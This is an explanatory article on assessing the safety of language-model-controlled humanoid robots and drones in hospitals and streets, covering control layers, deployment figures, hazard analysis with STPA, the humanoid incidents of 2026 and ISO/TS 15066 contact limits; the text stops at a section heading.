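# Drones and humanoid robots controlled by language models in shared spaces: how to assess their safety and oversee them

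## What these machines are and how language models control them

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is meant for rooms and tools designed for people. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Both are older than the language models behind today's chatbots and can work without them. Since about 2022, roboticists have been connecting large language models (neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text) to robots, so that a person can assign a job in ordinary words and software works out the steps.

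Two examples of such machines are a humanoid, 1.7 m tall and 70 kg, that fetches supplies on a hospital ward, and a 5 kg drone that delivers parcels to a street with a school. Before either starts work, somebody has to decide whether to allow it. That person will want a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Many of the people at risk are bystanders, who neither operate the machine nor agreed to its presence. The safety case has to begin by identifying the software that moves the machine, because that determines which tests are meaningful.

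### From "bring the saline to room 4" to the motors

Suppose a nurse says "bring the saline to room 4". Software turns the speech into text and passes it, with a description of the scene, to a language-model planner, a large language model that turns these inputs into a sequence of steps. The steps might be to walk to the supply room, find a saline bag, grasp it, walk to room 4, and put it on the bedside table.

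*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the older design. The developer prepares a library of skills, such as "move to" and "grab", and the language model only selects skills and puts them in order. The model can choose the wrong skill or the wrong bag, but it cannot produce a movement that is not in the library. This design has the advantage that an assessor can test each skill separately.

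The newer approach is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movement commands directly, without choosing from a list of skills. For example, given the instruction "Grasp the bag" and a picture of the shelf, it outputs commands that move the arm and hand.

Either design runs on top of a low-level controller, the fast software that drives the motors and keeps the robot balanced. A two-legged humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning that it needs power and continuous control to stay upright, so this controller must keep running while a planner computes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes hierarchical humanoids, in which a vision-language layer sits on top of a learned whole-body controller, from end-to-end ones, which go from language to joint movements.

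*Introducing Helix 02* (2026), published by the Californian company Figure, describes a hierarchy of three layers. System 2 interprets the scene and the language and puts behaviours in order. System 1 takes in data from the cameras, touch sensors and joint positions, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure gives no rate for System 2. An unsigned third-party page, *Figure Helix*, says it ran 7 to 9 times a second in the original Helix of February 2025. The source is weak, but the rate is plausible because the slow layer of *LeVERB* (2025), a research system, runs 10 times a second, and the whole-body controller below it runs 50 times a second.

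The last column below is simple arithmetic for a robot that walks at 1 m/s.

| Layer | Its part in the saline errand | Rate | Distance walked between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a skill library | Writes the list of steps | Typically once per instruction, and again if a step fails | Possibly the whole errand |
| System 2 (*Figure Helix*, 2025 version) | Reads the scene and sets the current goal | 7–9 per second | 11–14 cm |
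| System 1 (Figure, Helix 02) | Sets targets for legs, arms and fingers | 200 per second | 5 mm |
| System 0 (Figure, Helix 02) | Balances and drives the joints | 1,000 per second | 1 mm |

The robot moves more than 10 cm between updates of the slow layer, so a quick reaction to a patient stepping out from behind a curtain has to come from a lower layer. System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the body. It can keep the robot upright, but it cannot steer around a patient because it has no camera input. In this design, either System 1 or separate safety equipment has to provide the quick reactions needed to avoid people, and an assessor should find out which.

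Figure's design also gives a person less to read. A skill-library planner produces steps in words, so a supervisor could remove one before the robot moves. In Figure's design, System 2 instead passes System 1 a set of numbers that encode the goal. System 0, which learned its job in simulation, replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure presents this as progress, and it may well be for smooth movement, but engineers could inspect the code, whereas they have to rely mostly on testing to check a trained network.

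### The drone's autopilot

A drone divides the work more clearly, because a conventional autopilot can fly it without using language. The autopilot adjusts the motors using readings from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its innermost loop typically corrects the aircraft's rotation several hundred to a thousand times a second, while slower loops hold speed and position and follow a list of waypoints.

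If a drone uses a language model, the model plans the mission and the autopilot flies it. The model might turn "leave the parcel at the house opposite the school, but keep away from the playground" into waypoints and a drop point, once before take-off and perhaps again if something changes. If the model stops responding in mid-flight, the autopilot can keep the aircraft stable and continue the mission it already has. But the autopilot will also steadily fly a badly chosen mission, including one that has the aircraft hover above a playground while children are using it.

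Drone delivery developed without language models. The American company Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, years before the first language-model planners for robots, and by its own count passed a million commercial deliveries in April 2024. A delivery drone sold "with AI" may therefore have no language model. The assessor should find out whether it has one and what that model can change, because a model that picks the drop point matters far more than one that writes the customer's text message.

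### Autonomous, scripted or driven by a person

Publicity for robots mixes up autonomous action, scripted motion and teleoperation. In autonomous action, the machine's own software selects movements based on current sensor readings. In scripted motion, the machine replays movements that somebody planned beforehand. In teleoperation, a person controls the machine from a distance, either fully or for single steps. The three can look identical on video, and a language model can accompany any of them. For example, a robot may use a language model to chat while its arms replay a routine.

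Figure claims that most humanoids seen jumping, dancing or doing yoga replay motions planned offline, with limited feedback, and that the behaviour collapses if an object shifts. Figure sells the alternative, so this is not a neutral description of the competition. But it suggests a cheap test, which is to move the saline bag while the robot is reaching for it. A replay will miss. An autonomous robot may adjust, and so may a human driver, so the assessor also needs the connection log for the demonstration. (Pulling the network cable is a cruder check, since some planners run on remote computers and would stop as well.)

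The home robot NEO, from the company 1X, shows how much a demonstration can differ from the product. It has a large language model on board, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, but a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026, adds that the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. These results are evidence about the robot's body, its connection and its human operator, but not about the model that is supposed to take over later.

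1X says openly that owners can book a session in which an employee drives the robot through a job it has not learned, and that the recordings help to train the model. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese maker Unitree has likewise told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation for training. Developers have a commercial reason to collect teleoperation data from robots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes such data as scarce, and developers fill the gap with human motion capture, video and simulation.

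A remote driver also gives the hospital one more possible point of failure. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. A ward robot that switches between its own software and a remote driver needs separate safety evidence for each mode and for the switch between them.

### What is in use by late 2026

Humanoid robot shipments have grown quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the firm's third-quarter count as over 16,000, which brings the nine-month total above 38,000.

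These numbers are not very reliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two other counts for the first half alongside Counterpoint's, 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, for Chinese makers alone. The counts probably differ partly because the sources define humanoids differently. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports, for example, that Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels as humanoids.

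A shipped robot is also not necessarily a working one. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

The remaining 2.7%, or about 600 machines, went to all other uses. That includes every humanoid shipped to homes and hospital wards in those six months, except any counted in the "guiding" category.

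Other analysts found much the same pattern for 2025. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, reports that makers produced over 20,000 humanoids that year and that only around 10% went into real-world applications. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from an investment site, relays an estimate by LinkerBot founder Alex Zhou that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 and that the number actually working is in the low thousands. Smart Analytics Global, however, assigns more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to "industrial and commercial applications", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both splits could be right if robots rented out to dance count as commercial.

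Humanoids meet the public mostly in theme parks, shops and reception areas. IT之家 reports that the leading maker, Agibot, should have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. It also reports that a pharmacy project by the maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from pilot to daily operation. Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

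In American warehouses, Agility Robotics claims more than 65,000 operating hours across nine facilities for its robot Digit, as da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. But Nexithon Technologies, working from Agility's filing, found three robots at the company's flagship customer and $174,362 of revenue in the first half of 2026. In car manufacturing, BMW says that a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours in 2025. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that BMW's account also describes extra barriers and partitions. The account is useful evidence of endurance, but because of those barriers it shows little about how the robot would perform on a hospital ward, with patients around it.

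Home use has barely begun. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000 and promised American deliveries in 2026, but in November 2026 SMARTmania still described the first owners' experience as yet to come. Figure tested its newer Helix 2.5 in 30 homes new to the robot and reports that it completed 56% of trials in tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds. An otherwise comparable model without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures and have not been peer reviewed. The improvement is large, but a robot that fails nearly half of these household tasks is still far from ready for a hospital ward.

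None of these counts has a separate category for hospitals. A hospital that used a humanoid to fetch saline would be an early adopter, with little evidence of how such robots had performed elsewhere.

None of the counts sorts robots by software, so any estimate of how many plan with a language model is partly a guess. Entertainment robots can do their job with scripts, and a reception robot can answer questions through a language model while following a fixed route. Wang expects near-term deployments to stay mostly semi-autonomous, with rule-based control or teleoperation for certain tasks. Some makers, including Galbot, do have VLAs at work. This suggests that robots whose movements around people depend on a language model or VLA are a small minority of those shipped, probably thousands at the very most.

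### When nobody has written the program yet

Industrial robots are much older and more numerous. Market Business News, citing the International Federation of Robotics, reports that five million were in operation in 2025. Traditionally, such a robot repeats a fixed program. A safety engineer could read the program, work out every point the arm could reach, fence off that space and fit the gate with a switch that stopped the machine. The engineer did not need to judge whether the robot's actions were sensible, because the programmer had already done so.

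The robot on the ward can't be fenced off, because it has to bring things to people. It also has no finished program to read, because the model generates the plan for "bring the saline to room 4" only after the nurse speaks. The same words may produce a different plan tomorrow, because the room has changed or because the model's output varies from run to run. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can specify or test every case in advance under these conditions. They divide the safety of such robots into three dimensions.

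*Action safety* means that a movement stays within physical limits, such as those on force, speed and distance from people. The fence and the speed limit were meant to ensure this.

*Decision safety* is whether an action is right in its context. An action can be unsafe in this sense even if the movement stays within physical limits. Kim and colleagues borrow the example of a soft toy that a robot must not put on a hot stove. On the ward, the robot might pick up concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill, instead of saline. If it carried the drug slowly and set it down gently beside the right bed, no force sensor would detect the mistake.

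*Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot's behaviour predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period of contact, so that physical, mental and social risks stay acceptable. A robot that delivers the correct bag but walks silently into a dark room at three in the morning does not meet this standard. Too much trust is also a failure, because nurses may stop reading the label after six months of correct deliveries.

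A safeguard for one dimension of safety can be useless for another. A filter that limits force and speed cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could detect it is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore want several separate safeguards outside the main model. Their position paper claims that action safety is "relatively well understood", which is truer of an arm on a factory floor than of a 70 kg machine that falls over when it loses power. The three-way division still holds, and it shows what a supplier's test report leaves out. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety. A hospital that asks for evidence will therefore probably receive a good deal about contact forces and very little about whether the robot brings the right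 bag.

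## Describing the place and listing what can go wrong

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated place, so an assessor starts by writing both down. The description should give the rooms and the hours, the people who will be there, and what the machine may and may not do. Just writing "a hospital" is too vague. If the assessor leaves something out here, such as the night shift, it will probably be missing from the rest of the assessment.

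The description for the humanoid could read like this. One robot works on a single ward at all hours. It walks between the supply room, the corridor and the patients' rooms. It may take sealed supplies from open shelves and either put them on a bedside table or hand them to a nurse. It may not touch patients, carry anything hot or sharp, or approach a bed while staff are treating someone. Nurses give it orders. If a patient asks it for something, it may only call a nurse.

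The drone delivers parcels to gardens on the school's street. Its language model uses the customer's delivery note to choose each drop point. The drone is not allowed to cross the playground, descend over people, or fly in the street while children are arriving at school or going home.

Prohibitions are only useful if somebody can check them. A tester can check "must not enter a room with a closed door between 22:00 and 06:00", but "must not disturb patients" is too vague to test. The description should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a visitor pushing the robot to see what happens or a tired nurse asking it to hold a patient's arm.

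### Who is there, and who can stop it

The same robot can be acceptable in a warehouse but unacceptable in a house. The table compares typical places. Anyone assessing a real building would replace each entry with facts about that building.

| Setting | Who is present | Who can move away | Who gives orders | Who can stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Residents, guests, children, pets; usually nobody with training | Most adults, but not a baby or somebody asleep | Anyone who speaks to it, including a child, and sometimes a remote operator | The owner, if awake and at home |
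| Hospital ward | Patients, visitors, trained staff | Staff and most visitors, but not many of the patients | Nurses; patients and visitors will try | A nurse within reach; a patient in bed can at most call out |
| School | Many children, few adults | Most children, though some will run towards it | Teachers; a whole class will try | One teacher, who is also watching the class |
| Workplace | Mostly trained adults, plus cleaners and contractors | Nearly everyone | Workers with that job | Several people who know where the button is |
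| Street below the drone | Residents, passers-by, schoolchildren | Only people who notice it in time | The operator, and customers through their delivery notes | The remote operator; nobody in the street |

The home rates poorly in almost every column. A columnist in Mint (2026) wants a hardware switch that cuts power to the robot's motors and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or a voice command. This is reasonable, but cutting the power can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody.

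In a hospital, the people nearest a machine often know the least about it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a study of MammoBot, a prototype robot with two arms that hold patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. The radiographer is trained and uses the machine routinely, but the patient encounters it only about once every three years, may be in pain or frightened, and cannot simply step back. The radiographer cannot hold the patient during the exposure because of the radiation.

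Either the patient or the radiographer can therefore stop MammoBot by saying "stop". The radiographer can also use the control screen, and a separate hardware emergency stop disables the motors. A voice command would be little help to a ward patient who wears a breathing mask or speaks another language. The entry under "who can stop the machine" should therefore name actual people and state what they are able to do.

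### From a hazard to a decision

ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machines, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The robot's weight is a hazard because the robot weighs 70 kg and can fall on somebody. A hazardous situation arises when a person is within reach of the hazard, for example when the robot stands beside an occupied bed. The assessor then estimates how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how much time people spend near the robot (exposure), how often the robot falls, and whether a person could get out of the way (avoidance).

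Some invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose the robot makes 60 deliveries a day and spends 30 seconds beside a bed each time. That is half an hour a day, or about 180 hours a year. If it falls once in 1,000 hours, and one fall in four is towards the bed, it will fall on a bed about once in 22 years. A hospital with 20 such robots should expect this about once every 13 months.

Severity is high because a frail patient may not survive a broken hip. The chance of avoiding the robot is close to nil, because a patient in bed cannot roll away in the second or so it takes to fall. A nurse on her feet might step clear, so the same fall needs a separate entry for each group of people.

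The next step is to reduce the risk. ISO 12100 puts design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and training. If the hospital puts a shelf by each door and the robot leaves nine deliveries in ten there, bedside visits drop from 60 a day to 6. The 22 years become 220, without any change to the robot. A sign warning about falling robots would not help the patients, who cannot move. After each change, the assessor goes through the list again, because the change can create a new hazard. For example, the shelf could narrow the doorway for a bed.

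Many organisations score severity and frequency from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores instead of estimating rates. This is quicker, but it gives a daily bruise (severity 1, frequency 5) the same score as a very rare death (severity 5, frequency 1).

### When every part works

The arithmetic works better for falls than for wrong deliveries, because engineers can measure how often a robot falls. Suppose the nurse asks the robot to take saline to room 4, but the patient there moves to room 6 and somebody else takes the bed. The robot delivers the right bag to the wrong patient, even though its motors, cameras, planner and controller would all pass their tests.

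Two older methods would probably miss this. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis goes through the components one by one, listing how each could fail and what would follow. Both are good at finding faults such as a worn joint or a flat battery, but the problem on the ward doesn't involve a broken part.

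Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) goes further and attributes most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control. It is hard to prove that these cause most accidents, but the case for looking beyond component failures does not depend on it.

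*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), a set of teaching slides from MIT, describes the method in four steps. First, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, including the losses to prevent, such as injury to a patient. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. On the ward, commands pass from the nurse through the planner to the low-level controller. Information returns through sensors and through whatever the nurse can see of the robot.

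In the third step, the analyst goes through every command in the diagram and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four types. Applied to the command "open the hand", they are:

- The command is missing when safety requires it. The nurse pulls at the bag and the robot keeps hold.
- The command comes when it is unsafe. The hand opens while the bag is above a patient's face.
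- The command comes too early or too late. The hand opens before the nurse has a grip.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The hand opens halfway, and the bag hangs from one finger.

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because opening the hand is usually safe. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023), Thomas uses the example of a car's computer giving the "shift to park" command while the car is moving. An entry for the ward would be "the planner gives the open-hand command while the nurse has no grip on the bag".

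The fourth step is to find out why a controller might give such a command. Often its record of the situation is wrong. For example, a touch sensor may correctly register pressure from the nurse's sleeve, but the planner then records that she has taken the bag. The analysis leads to a testable requirement, such as opening the hand only after a steady half-second pull.

MammoBot offers some evidence that this works on a hospital robot. Stefanakos and colleagues mapped the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They then applied STPA and an older technique, SHARD, in which analysts consider what happens if each step is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of the machine's state, and responded with requirements that make safety depend less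 on a person acting at exactly the right moment.

Both techniques direct analysts towards timing and unwanted actions, so the team could be expected to find such hazards. The study does not show how often they would injure anyone. STPA gives no probabilities either, so the hospital still needs estimates of severity, exposure and avoidance, and should ask the supplier how often the joints fail. Stefanakos and colleagues also warn that a design-stage analysis loses value if the finished machine differs from the design. This is a permanent problem for a robot whose maker replaces its language model every few months.

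Language models can help list what can go wrong. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which has a language model fill in a grid of 12 boxes for each command before the robot gets a plan. The grid, which people can also fill in on paper, crosses three levels (task, environment and user) with four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). For "bring me some tea", the hot liquid is a hazard at the task level, a wet floor at the environment level, and a patient's tremor at the user level.

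Letting the model write the whole analysis would be unwise. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies several failures of such tools, including reports that go out with unresolved validation errors and doctored descriptions that steer the result. A model similar to the robot's own planner may also overlook the same dangers as the planner. The model is more useful as a second check, after people have made their own list.

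### A short table for each machine

These entries are only the start of an analysis. Every row describes something that could happen even when all the parts are working. The severity, exposure and avoidance entries are judgements that the hospital or the drone operator would have to replace with local evidence.

For the humanoid on the ward:

| Unsafe command | How it could happen | Severity, exposure, avoidance | First measure to consider |
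|---|---|---|---|
| The planner selects potassium chloride instead of saline | Somebody put the bag in the wrong bin, and the labels look alike | Can kill; every fetch; avoidable only if a nurse reads the label | Barcode check before the robot leaves the supply room |
| The planner sends the robot into a room while a patient is standing behind the door | The cameras cannot see through the door | Broken bones; several times a day; poor for a frail patient | Robot waits outside until a nurse calls it in |
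| No command moves the robot aside when a patient's heart stops | Its job is to wait by the bed, and nobody wrote a rule for emergencies | Can kill; rare; staff lose seconds pushing it away | Waiting place outside the room |
| The controller keeps moving the limbs after a fall | It continues the last movement although the robot is lying down | Broken bones; rare; poor for anyone on the floor nearby | Separate tilt sensor that cuts motor power once the robot is flat |

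For the drone in the street:

| Unsafe command | How it could happen | Severity, exposure, avoidance | First measure to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model picks a drop point at the school | The customer wrote "by the gate", and the school has a gate too | Serious head injury; any vague note; poor, since children may not look up | Model may choose only from drop points that a person has surveyed |
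| The autopilot descends while a child is running into the garden | The garden was empty in the last image | Serious injury; every delivery; some chance, because the drone is noisy | Climb away if anything enters the drop area |
| No command cancels the flight when school closes early | The model has the usual timetable | Serious injury; a few days a year, but with many children; poor | A telephone line on which the school can halt flights |
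| The autopilot flies straight home across the playground after losing its link | The return function works exactly as designed | Serious injury; rare; poor | Fixed return route around the school |

Few of these measures require a cleverer language model. Most limit what the model can choose or give somebody else a say.

### The humanoid incidents of 2026

An assessor can check such a list against past incidents. In 2026, several humanoids hit people or nearly did. Videos of these incidents spread around the world, but the causes are much less clear than what the videos show.

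In August, a humanoid fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), its remote-control link had reportedly failed, and it thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to power it down. Mint reports that they had to pin it to the floor to switch it off. A lost link could explain why the operator had no control, but not why the limbs kept moving. The robot should have had a safe response to a lost link, but either it had none or the response failed.

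In the Shaoxing incident on 7 September, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand without hurting him. The reports disagree about the setting and about whether a cause was given. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, describes a routine test and says that the developers blamed either the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Khaama Press describes a public demonstration and reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause.

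Reports disagree even about who made the robot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says it was supposed to mimic human movements. *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), from the Greek site iefimerida, names Unitree. If the robot was copying someone's movements, the kick could have been an accurate copy made at a bad moment, but that is a guess. For the hazard list, it matters more that the operator was standing within the robot's reach while holding its remote control.

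The shop incident in Saratov, Russia, became public at the start of September. A customer pushed a humanoid called Syoma, which then moved towards him with what looked like kicks and punches until staff held it and switched it off. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* reports no injuries and no public technical explanation. The movements could have come from a fault, a stored routine, an attempt to regain balance or remote control by a person. The incident may also have been staged. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) notes that the shop published the video itself, which led to suspicions of a publicity stunt.

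In the most serious of the four incidents, a robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach while performing martial arts at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), which relies on the newspaper Shanghai Daily, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. It reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff responded slowly. Lenta.ru's *Робот пнул ребенка в живот и попал на видео* (2026) reports that the incident happened in the Urumqi botanical garden and that the parents went to the police.

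The parents also said that staff were operating the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". This evidence is thin, but if it is correct, the incident is a clear case for using STPA, because the robot performed a kick correctly while a child was within range. A search for broken parts would have found nothing, but the entry "operator commands a kick while a spectator is within reach" leads directly to a barrier and a minimum distance.

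Other robots besides the one in Beijing have kept moving after a fall. NDTV describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and then kicked out at the performers around it. Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* mentions another G1 that fell during a show, thrashed its limbs and bloodied a man's nose. These accounts are the reason for the last row of the ward table. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed flip in Hangzhou. The company had not commented when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared.

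None of these reports attributes the movement to a language model. Most of the robots were performing or being tested, and people were apparently operating at least some of them. The incidents are therefore evidence of the dangers of strong limbs, poor ways of stopping the robots, and spectators standing too close.

### Why the videos give no injury rate

The videos can't give an injury rate because they provide neither a count of injuries nor a measure of use, such as hours near people. Shared videos include a robot kicking a child but would miss one bruising a technician in a laboratory without cameras. One event can also be mistaken for several when news outlets disagree about where it happened and who made the robot, and the Saratov video may not show an accident at all.

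The data on how much the robots were used is even weaker. Counterpoint reports that over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, but nobody knows how long they ran. If each ran for 10 hours, the two people reportedly hurt in these videos would mean one injury in 190,000 hours. If each ran for 1,000 hours, the rate would be one in 19 million. Both estimates leave out any injuries that nobody filmed.

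Official injury records fill only part of the gap. The American register of severe injuries at work, for example, covers employees who lose an eye, have an amputation or are admitted to hospital. The boy in Urumqi and the customer in Saratov were not employees, and the operator in Shaoxing was unhurt, so none of them would have appeared in it even if they had been in the United States. An emergency department might record that a robot struck a child, but probably not the software version or whether somebody was controlling it. A near miss usually leaves no public record unless somebody films it.

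## Contact, falls and emergency stops in humanoid robots

Without an injury rate for humanoids, an assessor has to use forces and energies to estimate harm. Industrial robotics has limits on how hard a machine may press or strike a person, but no comparable limit for a 70 kg machine that falls over, which a two-legged robot can do when someone cuts its power.

### How hard a robot may press or strike

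The contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots working next to people. Its main rule, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* by the American robotics trade association A3, is that a robot may touch a person, but the contact must not cause pain or injury. In 2025 ISO merged these requirements into ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The contact limits are now in Part 2, which covers the complete installation.

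The specification divides the human body into 29 areas and sets a pressure limit and a force limit for each. DGUV (2019), the association of German accident insurers, explains that the pressure limit applies to edges and corners and the force limit to blunt surfaces. A padded forearm spreads its push over a large area, so the pressure can stay low while the force injures deeper tissue or knocks somebody over. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for manufacturers and inspectors, a robot that exceeds either limit fails.

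The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand between its arm and a bed rail. A bump, or transient contact, ends quickly because the person moves back. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that people can tolerate more force in a bump. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets most of its limits for bumps at twice those for clamping, but it gives no bump limits for the skull, forehead or face. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says impacts to the head and neck are not allowed.

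These are some of the values in the 2016 specification. A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg.

| Body area | Clamping, pressure | Clamping, force | Bump, force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 N/cm² | 130 N | No value |
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | 220 N |
| Back of the weaker hand | 190 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh | 250 N/cm² | 220 N | 440 N |
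| Shin | 220 N/cm² | 130 N | 260 N |

### How testers measure contact

A tester checks these limits by letting the robot hit or squeeze an instrument. The instrument in DGUV's guide is fixed in place and contains a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body area: 10 N/mm for the abdomen, 25 N/mm for the chest, 75 N/mm for a hand and 150 N/mm for the forehead. It takes at least 1,000 readings a second, and a filter removes vibrations above 100 Hz. If the robot fails, engineers first lower its force and speed limits. If the pressure is still too high, they add padding or enlarge the contact surfaces. Vincent and Dossogne (2021) report in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* that ISO approved a project in 2021 to specify such test methods in more detail.

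Under the guide, the tester may count only those limits on force and speed that a safety function enforces, a rule that is especially important for a robot controlled by a neural network. Suppose the ward robot's VLA usually moves the hand at 0.3 m/s, but no safety function would stop it from moving at 2 m/s. The tester then has to assume 2 m/s. A supplier can't replace this test with a video of several hundred gentle handovers.

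The test also has to include whatever the robot is holding. Control Design reports that at a 2016 conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable if it handles a knife. Even if the ward robot carries nothing sharp, the corner of a hard plastic box could exceed a pressure limit at a force that a saline bag would spread harmlessly.

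ISO/TS 15066 also has a formula for estimating the force of a bump, which treats the person as a mass on a spring. The peak force is F = v√(μk), where v is the speed at which the person and robot approach each other, k is the stiffness of the body area, and μ combines their masses (1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot). For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm.

If the 70 kg robot walks into someone's chest at 1 m/s as a rigid body, the force is about 800 N, nearly three times the limit. It would have to slow to 0.35 m/s to comply. An arm that behaves like a 4 kg mass could move at about 0.9 m/s. Padding would help in both cases, but a supplier that has tested only the arm has missed the more dangerous whole-body collision.

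### Why the limits fit a ward badly

The pressure limits are based on tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small, angular plunger against 100 adult volunteers until it began to hurt. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes this work and earlier literature searches for injury data. The force limits have weaker support. Fraunhofer IFF calls them preliminary and says that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. It has since tested more than 100 adult volunteers with a pendulum and a clamping device, and has proposed replacements.

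The onset of pain is a cautious limit for a healthy adult, because pain normally starts well below the force that causes injury. The margin is smaller for a patient with fragile skin, brittle bones or blood-thinning medication, and a sedated patient may feel no pain at all. DGUV's guide also assumes that a person moves away after a bump. A patient in bed can't, so the robot presses her into the mattress. For patients in bed, the hospital should use the clamping limits, which are half as high.

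The model also fits children poorly. The 40 kg that the formula assigns to an adult's chest is more than most eight-year-olds weigh, and a small child's head is level with the robot's hands. DGUV wants the layout of the workplace to prevent contact with the head even during foreseeable misuse. An engineer can do that for an arm on a bench by keeping its path low and away from the worker's face, but it is harder for a robot that walks around a hospital ward, where patients' heads are low because they are lying in bed.

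A humanoid's body also makes contact testing harder. An industrial arm that repeats one path can hit people in only a few ways, which a tester can measure. A humanoid has dozens of joints and can strike with an elbow or a knee, or trap a finger in the gap behind its arm. DGUV recommends new measurements after a program change, but a VLA may produce a new movement with every instruction. It is more practical to test each limb at the highest speed and force that the safety functions permit, and to cover gaps that could trap fingers. Passing these tests would still be only a minimum, since DGUV's guide expressly excludes household, service and medical robots.

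### The claim that a humanoid could fracture a skull

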